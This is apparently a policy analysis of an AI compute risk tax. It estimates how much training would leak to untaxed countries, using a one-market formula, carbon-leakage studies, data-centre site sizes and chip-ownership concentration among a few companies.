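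*s* = 1 − (*L*\* ÷ (1 − *L*\*)) × (*e* ÷ *h*)

With a leakage limit of 10 percent, the United States could act alone if the ratio were 0.2. If it were 1, only the coalition of every country except China would meet the limit, and only barely. If it were 3, no coalition without China would. A government willing to accept 20 percent leakage instead would need 75 percent coverage at a ratio of 1 and 92 percent at a ratio of 3. At a ratio of 0.2, any coverage would be enough, because leakage could never exceed 17 percent.

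No single coverage threshold can be set until the elasticities are known. Uncertainty about them affects leakage more than the remaining uncertainty about the American share. If that share is between 67 and 77 percent, leakage at a ratio of 1 is between 19 and 25 percent. Changing the ratio from 0.2 to 3 raises leakage from 5 to 46 percent. Better elasticity estimates would therefore improve a leakage forecast more than a more accurate chip count would.

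In this model, wider coverage lowers total leakage because fewer untaxed data centres are left to grow, but it also raises the reward for being untaxed. Suppose both elasticities are 1 and every member cuts its own training by 10 percent. At 72 percent coverage, untaxed data centres grow by 5.6 percent. At 90 percent, they grow by 8.2 percent, because more of their competitors pay the tax and the price rises further.

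The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **One world market.** If export controls or security rules keep developers from renting in some countries, those countries' data centres cannot take over the work, and leakage is lower.
- **Competition.** The formula treats every data centre as too small to affect the price. In reality a few companies own most of the chips, often on both sides of the coalition's border.
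- **Identical compute.** A unit outside must be as useful as a unit inside. Older or weaker chips, or chips scattered over many small sites, would replace less of the lost training than their number suggests.
- **A small tax.** With constant elasticities of 1 and 72 percent coverage, a tax that halved the coalition's supply would cause 27 percent leakage instead of 22.

The formula also leaves out the tax's effect on world chip prices.

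### What determines the two elasticities

Neither elasticity is well known for AI training, but some of the factors that determine them are. Untaxed data centres can add new chips only slowly, because installation takes months and a typical new building takes years in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model. New construction therefore adds almost nothing to *h* over a few months.

Owners can switch existing chips to other uses much faster. Frontier research and training used only about 17 percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If untaxed owners also use 17 percent of their compute this way, raising that share to 18 percent would increase their research and training by about 6 percent without any new chips. So *h* could be fairly high even in the short run, if those owners can break their other commitments and their chips suit large training runs.

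The formula depends on the product *h*(1 − *s*), so *h* has to refer to the same compute as *s*. Otherwise, a higher coverage figure can make leakage look smaller than it is. Using the American share of frontier training, roughly 80 to 87 percent, reduces leakage from 22 percent to between 12 and 17 percent if the ratio stays at 1, but it may not. Suppose outsiders have 28 percent of the relevant compute and would expand it by 1 percent in response to a given price rise. That adds 0.28 percent to the world total. If they have only 14 percent of the training but can draw on the same chips, adding the same amount means expanding by 2 percent. Then *h* is twice as large and leakage hasn't changed.

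On the demand side, a developer facing a higher price can train smaller models, run fewer experiments or put more effort into efficient algorithms. These options raise *e* and reduce leakage. Competition between developers lowers *e*, because a laboratory that expects to lose its customers if it falls six months behind may pay almost any price for compute. OpenAI's plan to triple its spending on compute in 2026 would fit this pattern, but it can't be used to estimate *e*, because the company's revenue and access to capital were growing too.

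Both elasticities should rise over time, as data-centre owners build and developers adapt. Leakage starts low and then grows only if untaxed supply at first adjusts more slowly than developers do. This is likely because data centres take time to build, but it might not hold if existing chips were suddenly moved into training.

ITIF's argument implies leakage of 100 percent, which would happen only if developers kept buying the same amount at any price, or if untaxed data centres could expand without limit at the current price. Neither is realistic within a year or two. But a ratio of 3 is enough to produce leakage of 46 percent, which would already be serious.

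### Coalition size in models of carbon pricing

Carbon pricing has the same basic problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, and when a country prices emissions, some of them may move to countries that don't. Economists calculate the carbon leakage rate the same way as the compute leakage rate.

Böhringer, Fischer and Rosendahl (2011), in *Cost-effective unilateral climate policy design*, asked how leakage changes as a coalition grows. They began with ten identical countries, each making one product. Coalition members charge a carbon price, which in the illustrative settings makes their products 34 percent more expensive, and buyers partly switch to products from elsewhere. How readily they switch depends on the cross-price elasticity, the percentage by which demand for one country's product rises when another's price rises by 1 percent. Their formulas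 and settings give these leakage rates:

| Countries in the coalition | Leakage if buyers switch readily (cross-price elasticity 0.2) | Leakage if they switch less (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 98% | 48% |
| 5 of 10 | 78% | 32% |
| 9 of 10 | 27% | 8% |

Leakage falls as the coalition grows, as it does in the one-market model. But a coalition of nine countries whose customers switch readily leaks nearly as much as a coalition of five whose customers don't. Wider coverage again raises emissions in each untaxed country. With the higher elasticity, they rise by 6 percent when one country charges the price and by 69 percent when nine do.

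For more realistic numbers, Böhringer and colleagues used a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates production, trade and energy use across the world economy. Each coalition had to cut emissions by 20 percent, plus enough to offset any leakage. Leakage was 27 percent when the European Union acted alone and 10 percent when the United States did, for an average of 17 percent weighted by size. When the two acted together, leakage was well below that average. It fell again when the other industrialised countries joined, and again when Brazil, South Africa, India and China did. With the whole world in the coalition, leakage was zero by definition.

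The gap between the European Union's leakage rate of 27 percent and the United States' 10 percent is hard to explain by coverage. In 2004, the model's base year, the European Union produced about 15 percent of the world's emissions and the United States roughly a fifth. The one-market formula gives those leakage rates only if *h*/*e* is about 0.44 for the European Union and 0.14 for the United States. Which countries belong to a coalition can therefore matter as much as how much they cover. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) cites a model in which leakage through competition between industries drops from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joins the European Union's effort, because China is the main place the production would otherwise go.

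*EU Climate Policy in a Globalized World* (Richter and Wanner, 2025) uses a newer model with more than 150 countries or regions and finds a similar figure for Europe. If the European Union alone cuts its emissions by a third, more than a quarter of the cut leaks to other countries. A small coalition also achieves less because it has few emissions to cut. When every member cuts by a third and the coalition taxes the carbon in its imports, the European Union and the United States together lower world emissions by 7.1 percent, and the whole G7 with the rest of the European Union lowers them by 9.2 percent. The European Union, the United States and China could lower them by 16 percent.

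### How steeply leakage falls

A single model's results may depend on its design, so it helps to compare many. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) compiles 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Without a charge on imports, leakage was typically between 5 and 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. No estimate exceeded 41 percent.

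They then ran a regression to see which features of a study were associated with high or low leakage. After they removed outliers, the coefficient on coalition size was −0.141 for all estimates and −0.126 for those without a charge on imports. The smaller coefficient implies that raising coverage from 15 percent of world emissions (Europe) to 71 percent (most industrialised countries plus China) reduces leakage by about 7 percentage points. That is a small reduction for such a large coalition. The result also depends on removing the outliers, since neither coefficient is statistically significant when they are included.

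Chen and colleagues reviewed only studies of emissions trading, in which governments cap emissions and firms trade permits. The 25 modelling studies in their review estimated leakage at −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. Ten more percentage points of coalition coverage went with almost five points less leakage (a coefficient of about −0.48). This slope is three to four times as steep as Branger and Quirion's.

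The steeper line cannot hold over the whole range, because from the mean of 27 percent it would reach zero after another 57 points of coverage and then turn negative. The flatter line starts at 17 percent for Europe and would still give about 6 percent leakage with the whole world covered. The one-market formula correctly reaches zero at full coverage. With a ratio of 0.24, it matches the 17 percent for Europe and gives 6 or 7 percent at 71 percent coverage, where Branger and Quirion predict 10 percent with an interval from −3 to 22. Their evidence is compatible with the formula, but also with many other curves.

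The two reviews also disagree on how the type of model affects leakage estimates. Branger and Quirion found that general equilibrium models gave leakage about 6 points higher than other models did, while Chen and colleagues found that they gave leakage 17 points lower. The newer review includes studies of state-level schemes and of the power sector, where leakage can be very high. It is safe to conclude that wider coverage reduces leakage, but not to apply either slope to compute.

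There is more agreement that the size of the tax matters little for the leakage rate. Chen and colleagues found that the carbon price had an effect close to zero. Branger and Quirion mention one model in which European leakage rises from 15 to 21 percent as the target tightens from a 10 to a 30 percent cut, and another in which it falls from 32 to 27 percent. The tax rate doesn't appear in the one-market formula either. A higher AI risk tax would move more training abroad in absolute terms, but mostly because it would reduce training at home by more.

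### Two channels that reinforce each other

Carbon leaks through two main channels. In the competitiveness channel, factories that pay for carbon lose business to factories that don't. In the fuel channel, the coalition burns less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world fuel prices, so other countries burn more. The one-market model describes only the competitiveness channel.

Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, show that the channels reinforce each other, so an estimate that studies them separately and adds the results will be too low. They also find that the same elasticities push the channels in opposite directions:

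| | Fuel channel | Competitiveness channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel supply responds more to price | Less leakage | More leakage |
| Fuel demand responds more to price | More leakage | Less leakage |

The way fuel producers respond to prices affects leakage in two opposing ways. If mines and wells keep producing at almost any price, a fall in the coalition's demand lowers the price a lot, and other countries buy the fuel the coalition no longer wants. If producers cut back instead, little cheap fuel is left over. But foreign factories can then expand without driving up the price of fuel, which helps them take business from the coalition.

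In their simulations for the European Union, the fuel channel causes more leakage than the other channel unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand responds weakly. Chips are to compute what fuel is to carbon pricing, so a forecast based only on the one-market formula would omit leakage through the chip market, and the equivalent channel in carbon pricing is usually the larger one.

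The distinction also affects the remedies. A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the carbon that foreign producers emitted. In Richter and Wanner's model, it lowers Europe's leakage from more than 25 percent to about 18 percent, and Branger and Quirion found an average reduction of 6 percentage points. It cannot remove leakage entirely because it doesn't address cheaper fuel abroad or goods that foreign factories sell to one another. The AI equivalent would be a charge on selling access within the coalition to models trained outside it. That would protect taxed developers in their home market, but would not cover research that never becomes a product or models sold only elsewhere.

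Even a two-channel model leaves out a good deal. Karney, Fullerton and Baylis (2025), in *A Model of the Model*, identify seven economic determinants of carbon leakage and use them to explain the results of three large models. A formula with one share and two elasticities can show why coverage matters, but it is unlikely to predict leakage to within a few percentage points.

### What happened after governments priced carbon

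Modelled leakage is a forecast. Researchers have also looked for leakage after the fact, by comparing regulated firms or regions with similar unregulated ones. Chen and colleagues pooled the better of these studies in four groups:

| Where leakage might appear | Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | No significant effect |
| Transfers of emissions within a firm | 4 | No significant effect overall; found only in China's regional pilot schemes |
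| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | Not significant overall; a small, significant rise in coal power outside the regulated states |
| Investment | 4 | A significant shift to unregulated places |

The absence of an effect on trade is weaker evidence of low leakage than it appears. Most of the trade studies cover the early years of the European Union's scheme, when the most exposed industries received many of their permits free and so had little reason to move. A tax that exempted the developers most likely to leave would also show low leakage, but it would accomplish little.

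The findings on investment matter most for AI. In China's pilot schemes, firms shifted investment to unregulated places within about three years, although permits cost only about $5 per tonne on average. Evidence from Europe points to less leakage. A study using confidential data from Germany's central bank, described in Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, found that regulation had not increased investment outside the European Union for the vast majority of internationally active German companies under the European scheme. Some of the research that Chen and colleagues pooled may explain the difference, because it found that firms moved more readily in trade-intensive industries and in those with less capital tied to one place.

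Existing mills make up most of a steel company's capacity and may take decades to replace, but about two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. A tax that only influenced where companies put new chips would affect most of the stock within a year or two. Leakage through investment would therefore happen faster in AI than in heavy industry.

### From carbon to chips

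If compute leaked as carbon does in the models, an American tax alone could keep leakage to about 10 percent. At about 15 percent coverage, European carbon leakage is 17 percent in Branger and Quirion's regression and 27 percent in the model by Böhringer and colleagues, which correspond to ratios of 0.24 and 0.44. With the same ratios, an American tax with 72 percent coverage would have leakage of 6 to 11 percent. Keeping leakage to 10 percent would take coverage of 54 to 74 percent.

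The comparison with carbon leakage is reasonable in the respects the formula describes. In both cases, the harm doesn't depend much on where the activity takes place, the tax covers only part of a global industry, and untaxed producers gain when taxed ones cut back. But some of the numbers behind carbon leakage don't carry over to AI compute. Using them would make leakage look too high in some cases and too low in others.

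Distance limits leakage much more in heavy industry than in AI training. Cement and steel are costly to ship, and many buyers prefer a particular supplier. Most models of carbon leakage include this reluctance to switch, and Branger and Quirion found that assuming high instead of low willingness to switch adds about 3.4 points to leakage. A trained AI model is a file, so a developer can train it in another country and serve customers from anywhere, as Alibaba and ByteDance have done by training in Southeast Asia. This pushes leakage from AI training above the carbon figures.

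Electricity may be the closer comparison for that reason. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it, and it can cross a state border almost instantly. Chen and colleagues cite a model that puts leakage from California's carbon market at 45 percent. Steel can be vulnerable too. *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation* gives simple formulas for industries where the rules cover only some firms, and its illustrative estimate for European steel is 25 to 30 percent or much higher. But California and Europe are small parts of the markets they trade in, while a coalition with 72 percent of the world's compute would leave far less capacity outside.

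That capacity would also be harder to expand. Power companies near a state with a carbon price can often run their gas plants for more hours. An untaxed country that wants to train more models needs advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to US export licensing, as well as buildings and grid connections to run them. Until those arrive, it can only take chips from other uses. This pushes leakage below the carbon figures, at least for the first year or two.

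The spread of knowledge could also reduce leakage. Cleaner technology developed under a carbon price can spread to countries without one and may lower their emissions, which is why leakage is negative in some models. If a tax slowed the leading AI laboratories, developers elsewhere would have fewer new techniques to copy. If the tax rewarded safeguards, other developers might adopt them once they were cheap. It is unclear how much either effect would matter.

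The largest difference from carbon may be that fewer decisions determine leakage. Thousands of factories emit carbon, so an average describes their behaviour fairly well. OpenAI alone had about a quarter of the estimated frontier training capacity at the end of 2025. Leakage could jump within three months if one such company moved its training out of the coalition, or stay near zero for years if none did. The formula averages over these possibilities. It also treats a relocated training run as no more dangerous than the one it replaces, which may understate the risk.

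The short construction record and the scarcity of chips make a ratio well below 1 plausible soon after a tax begins. Over several years, a ratio of 1 or more is also plausible, because data centres can be built almost anywhere with power and training runs can move to them. On these assumptions, an American tax might leak around 5 to 10 percent at first and 20 percent or more later. These figures are judgments informed by the carbon evidence, not calculated from it.

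Once a tax was in place, a government could use the formula in reverse to estimate the ratio from the leakage it observed. If an American tax with 72 percent coverage leaked 15 percent, the ratio would be about 0.63, and keeping leakage to 10 percent would take 82 percent coverage. The United States could reach that by adding either China or, on the central estimate, the allies and the Gulf states.

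Leakage of 15 percent would be difficult to measure, however. Suppose the tax reduced American training by 10 percent, or 7.2 percent of the world total. Leakage of 15 percent would make untaxed compute about 4 percent larger than it would be without the tax. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so a 4 percent difference would be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors in the estimates. Officials would learn more by following the few companies that do most of the training and asking, for each new site outside the coalition, whether the company had planned it before the tax.

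## Whether the uncovered compute could train a frontier model

A coalition could keep leakage low and still leave one untaxed developer enough chips to train a dangerous model. Coverage is a percentage, but a training run needs an absolute number of chips. If every country but China had taxed compute at the end of 2025, 90 percent coverage would have left 2 million H100e untaxed. OpenAI's whole fleet was about 1.7 million at the time. The world's stock has since grown, so the same percentages leave more:

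| Coverage | Uncovered at the end of 2025 (20 million sold) | Uncovered in mid-2026 (31 million sold) |
|---|---|---|
| 72% (United States) | 5.6 million | 8.7 million |
| 82% (United States and China) | 3.6 million | 5.6 million |
| 90% (every country but China) | 2.0 million | 3.1 million |

Some of these chips had not yet been installed. If 20 to 25 million H100e were running in mid-2026, a tenth of that would be 2 to 2.5 million, which is more than OpenAI had six months earlier. An outsider could also do a lot with less compute. OpenAI had only about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

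### How many chips a frontier run takes

The number of chips a run needs depends on its size, the speed of the chips and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × length of the run in seconds)

The largest training run whose size is publicly known produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations per second, a fifth of its 8-bit peak, it does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A 100-day run of Grok 4's size would then need about 145,000 H100s, and one of 10²⁷ operations would need about 290,000. That fits a rougher estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, where Epoch AI's Josh You puts the minimum at 200,000 GPUs and says the real number is probably higher.

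Developers rarely disclose the size of their runs, so some newer runs are probably larger than Grok 4's. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 720,000 H100e for 100 days. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. Some developers train with far fewer chips. Microsoft trained a recent MAI model on 8,192 Nvidia B200s for 459 hours, according to the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. That is equivalent to about 20,000 H100e for 19 days.

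A developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers during the run. You told Transformer that it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use half its GPUs for three months on a single run. Even so, 2 million running H100e would be enough for a 10²⁷ run with 1.7 million to spare. If one developer controlled all 2 million in one place, 90 percent coverage would clearly be too little.

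### Why the remainder is less useful than its total

No developer controls all of the uncovered compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 data centres in China, run by over 60 companies, with a combined capacity of just over 24 gigawatts. The average site has at most about 24 megawatts, a fortieth of the power available for computing at the largest American sites. The count includes data centres of every kind, so the average AI site may be larger.

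Epoch AI's list of large AI data centres shows the same contrast worldwide. In mid-2026 about a third of American compute was at sites with at least 145,000 H100e, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, compared with about 3 percent of the compute in all other countries combined. The list misses some sites, particularly smaller ones, but it would have to miss a great many large ones abroad to close that gap.

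Many of the uncovered chips are also weaker. The H100e unit accounts for their lower speed, but not their other drawbacks. A developer needs more slow chips to get the same compute, and so has more connections to manage and more parts that can fail. Even on Microsoft's modern chips, failures, restarts and similar interruptions took up about a tenth of the run. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

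Most of the uncovered chips are already used for other work. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. New chips may also be used for work other than training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported, but wants them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Those chips would provide roughly 80,000 H100e. Competing uses are the weakest of the three obstacles, because an owner, or a government that can give the owner orders, could reassign the chips.

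### Horinger and Colossus 2

One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it had 81,000 H100e in November, about 7 percent of the 1.1 million at Colossus 2, SpaceX's second site in Memphis.

Epoch AI judged that three buildings were running by looking in satellite images for finished structures, parked cars and the coloured smears left by spinning cooling fans. It excluded the northern part of the campus, where the cooling equipment looks too light for AI. The cooling equipment also indicates how much heat a building can remove, and so how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI combined this with company disclosures and a report that about 76 percent of the area's racks are occupied to reach an estimate of 170 megawatts. It then inferred from the dates and from what Huawei had available that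 the chips are Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and used their efficiency to convert the power into H100e.

Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less than half as much work per megawatt. The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. If Horinger were 1.4 times as large as estimated and Colossus 2 were smaller by the same factor, Horinger would still have only about 14 percent of Colossus 2's compute.

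*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) expects the site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e by then. The obstacle is the supply of chips rather than land or electricity, and that supply depends partly on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million H200s could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centres.

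Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, with about 130,000 H100e, and the one at Bayin Ulanqab has 123,000. Each has only 11 or 12 percent of Colossus 2's compute. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the developer Z.ai has finished a gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of computing equipment would provide about 480,000 H100e. For now, Z.ai reportedly runs several clusters of 10,000 chips each.

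### Training one model at several sites

A developer without one large site could try to combine several smaller ones. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data, and the groups then average their corrections to the model before the next step. At two bytes per parameter, the corrections for a model with a trillion parameters come to 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending them between two sites in three seconds takes a link of about 5 terabits per second, and one pair of optical fibres can carry 30 or more. Larger models and more sites need more fibres, but a company with its own cables can get them. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds.

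The largest companies already split training runs across several data centres. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, this way. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training run. By mid-2026 the two sites together had about 1.2 million H100e.

Developers without such cables can exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. On small language models, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while using 500 times less communication. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model with a version of this method, using machines on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations,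 roughly 8,000 times fewer than Grok 4's training took, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for a frontier model.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered chips. The model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The chips that generate the attempts need only an occasional copy of the updated model. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 GPUs only generated attempts. As developers put more of their compute into this kind of training, scattered chips become more useful.

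A single owner with several medium-sized sites and good cables between them could therefore train a model that none of the sites could train alone. Pooling the chips of rival companies, with Huawei chips in one city and smuggled Nvidia chips in another, would be much harder. Having the uncovered compute scattered probably raises the cost of a frontier run more than it limits the run's size.

### China's best models

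Chinese developers have already come close to the frontier with a small share of the world's compute. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In October, Epoch AI found that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model.

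If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a 1.7- to 2.6-fold difference in training compute. The actual gap is larger, at about 3.5-fold between leading laboratories by Parrack's estimate and sevenfold between the two countries. Chinese models are therefore better than one would expect from their compute alone.

This is partly because some Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, trained in Southeast Asia, where a tax in every country but China would apply. Chinese developers can also copy techniques from leading American developers and train on the output of those developers' models.

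Training entirely on Chinese chips seems possible, but it is harder to judge. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If those chips are about as fast as Huawei's 910C, the cluster has around 38,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what a run like Grok 4's would need to finish in 100 days. The parameter count is also weak evidence of how capable the model is.

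The evidence suggests that developers with a tenth of the world's compute, some rented chips and a leader to learn from can match the frontier of about half a year earlier. It is much weaker evidence that they could take the lead. Whether a risk tax would help them do so depends heavily on how much it slows the taxed developers. A one-year delay could put a Chinese laboratory in front even without more chips, while a two-month delay would leave Chinese laboratories behind.

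### A second test for a coalition

The first test of a coalition is its coverage. A second test is whether its tax reaches every site large enough for a frontier run. The table applies this test to a tax on data centres in the United States alone, using Epoch AI's site list with its projections to 1 July 2026:

| Size of the run | H100e needed for 100 days | American sites large enough | Sites elsewhere |
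|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 145,000 | 21 | 1 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 7 | 0 |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ (trend for mid-2026) | 720,000 | 4 | 0 |

The United States does much better on this test than on the first. It has 72 percent of all AI compute, but 96 percent of the compute at the sites in the first row and all of the compute in the other two. The only foreign site in the first row is DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100e. Epoch AI expected it to reach 490,000 by October, which would put it in the second row as well.

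The two tests can also rank potential members differently. Leaving out the United Arab Emirates hardly affects the first test. But the first phase of Stargate UAE will have about 250,000 H100e when full, enough for a training run like Grok 4's. Epoch AI's June list projected 2 million H100e there by 2028, although Emirati officials are now reconsidering the plan. A hundred small data centres spread across Europe could hold more chips than Stargate UAE but matter less for the second test.

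The second test also depends on who is taxed. An American tax on developers would cover OpenAI's training at Stargate UAE. It would also cover Microsoft's training at a site in Sines, Portugal, which Epoch AI projects will have 470,000 H100e in late 2027. It would not cover a foreign developer that later rented the same chips.

Counting single sites makes a coalition look safer than it is. A developer that trains for 200 days instead of 100 needs half as many chips. Horinger could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about six months if Huawei's chips worked as efficiently as H100s, which is doubtful. A developer could also link several sites, so officials should add together all the sites that one developer could use for a single run. They should also leave a margin for error, because the Johor site is so close to 290,000 H100e that a small mistake in its estimated power would move it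 across that threshold.

The right minimum size depends on what the coalition fears. If it fears that an untaxed developer will take the lead, the minimum should rise with the largest runs. Few sites outside the United States would qualify, because the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. If it fears any model above a certain capability level, the minimum should stay fixed, or even fall as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level. More untaxed sites would then qualify each year. For example, Bayin Ulanqab is too small today for a 100-day run like Grok 4's, but is on course to reach 388,000 H100e by the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI.

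## What ownership by a few companies means for coordinated pricing

A government could tax the companies that own AI chips instead of the places where the chips are installed. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A tax on so few owners is easier to collect and can reach American-owned chips abroad. But these companies can also resist a tax more effectively than thousands of small ones could. They can also try to agree on limits among themselves, which competition law may forbid.

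### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

| Owner | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 34–35% |
| CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla together | 1.5 million | 8% |
| Chinese companies (legal purchases and Huawei chips) | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| Chinese buyers of smuggled chips | 0.7 million | 3% |
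| Everyone else | 2.5 million | 13% |

The figure for Google comes from Epoch AI, which attributes almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e to Google's own TPUs. Epoch AI rounds Meta's share to roughly 10 percent. The rows for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and for everyone else are remainders, so errors in all the other rows carry over into them.

Estimating each customer's chips from its share of Nvidia's revenue would slightly undercount the hyperscalers' chips, because large buyers get discounts. They pay 5 to 10 percent less than smaller cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses. If hyperscalers buy half the chips at 90 percent of the full price, the average price is 95 percent, so they get 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as their share of revenue suggests.

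Epoch AI's publications give slightly different figures for the five companies' share. Its newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%". The newsletter's figure comes from the same dataset as the 71 percent, so either could plausibly be off by four or five points.

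"Ownership" here means control, not legal title. Epoch AI credits technology companies with some chips that they own jointly with outside investors, as SpaceX does at Colossus 2 and Meta will at its Hyperion data centre. A tax law would need a stricter definition. If it taxed only legal title, a company could put its chips into a joint venture with a foreign investor and keep using them.

Later data cover sales, not ownership. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 percent, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue from August to October 2026, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Sales to all other customers had grown 195 percent in a year, which implies that their share of the revenue rose from about 31 to 44 percent. That share may have stopped rising, since *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*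 (Tunguz, 2026) reports that it was 45.3 percent one quarter earlier.

Google and Amazon also get chips they design themselves. If these chips make up a quarter of new compute and the hyperscalers buy 56 percent of the rest, the hyperscalers receive about 67 percent of the total. They would then hold about 69 percent of a world stock of 50 million H100e at the end of 2026. This estimate is rough, partly because Nvidia's hyperscale category may include more than these five companies, but it suggests that their share has stopped growing.

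### American coverage by headquarters

An American tax on the chips that American companies own anywhere in the world would cover at least 79 percent of the world's AI compute, counting the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla. Coverage would be 91 percent if American companies also owned everything in the table's last row.

Smaller American owners probably hold only a small part of the last row. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which foreign governments support but companies mostly own, made up about 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. If Nvidia's chips provide about 70 percent of the world's compute, these projects hold up to a tenth of it, which would leave only 2 or 3 points of the row for the smaller American owners. A reasonable central estimate of American coverage is therefore 82 percent when compute is counted by the owner's headquarters, ten points more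 than when it is counted by location. Using the newsletter's figure of two-thirds for the hyperscalers' share would lower the minimum from 79 percent to about 75.

Allies matter less when compute is counted by who owns it rather than where it is. If American companies own 82 percent of the world's compute and Chinese companies own about 10 percent, companies from all other countries own about 8 percent, although those countries host 18 percent. A coalition of every country except the United States would cover 18 percent of compute by ownership, compared with 28 percent by location.

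A tax based only on headquarters would miss foreign companies' chips in the United States. Congress could tax both those chips and American companies' chips abroad, although choosing whether to tax by residence or by territory raises legal complications.

### What a small number of owners makes easier

Eight companies own 79 percent of the world's AI compute, so a tax office could assign a team of auditors to each. The office could also compare a company's declared chips with Nvidia's sales records, although Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and may not know who receives each chip.

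To tax frontier training, officials would need to count chips and also find out what they are used for, which is harder. Even Epoch AI cannot tell whether the largest share of the hyperscalers' compute goes to cloud customers, the companies' own AI laboratories or products such as social media feeds.

The five large developers used about 3.4 million H100e for research and training at the end of 2025, while the eight American owners had 15.7 million. A flat charge of $1,000 a year per H100e would raise about $16 billion from these owners, but only about a fifth of it would come from frontier research and training. Exempting other work would fix this, but it would give owners a reason to describe training as something else. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to classify because it resembles inference.

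An agreement also needs few parties when a few companies control most of the compute. Officials could negotiate with all the important ones together, and each company could watch its competitors for cheating. But a small group can organise against a tax just as easily. At $1,000 per H100e, Google would owe $5 billion a year, so it would have good reason to lobby heavily even if no other company helped. A small cloud company with the same objections would probably leave the lobbying to others.

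Large companies could also threaten to leave. If Google moved its headquarters abroad, the share of compute that the United States could tax based on company headquarters would fall from 82 to 57 percent. This seems unlikely, because most of Google's staff and business would remain in the United States, and Congress could still tax its chips there. A threat to put the next year's chips in another country is more believable, because a company can carry it out one data centre at a time.

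Ownership helps most with foreign sites. American-owned chips abroad make up at least 7 percent of the world's compute, or about 2.2 million H100e in mid-2026. Companies could easily use these chips to avoid a tax based on location. A company could move a training run from Virginia to its own data centre in Portugal and run its advertising models in Virginia instead. It would need no new building or supplier, and the same number of chips would be busy in each country. The 2.2 million H100e equal about two-thirds of the compute used for all frontier research and training at the end of 2025, although few of the foreign sites are big enough for the largest runs.

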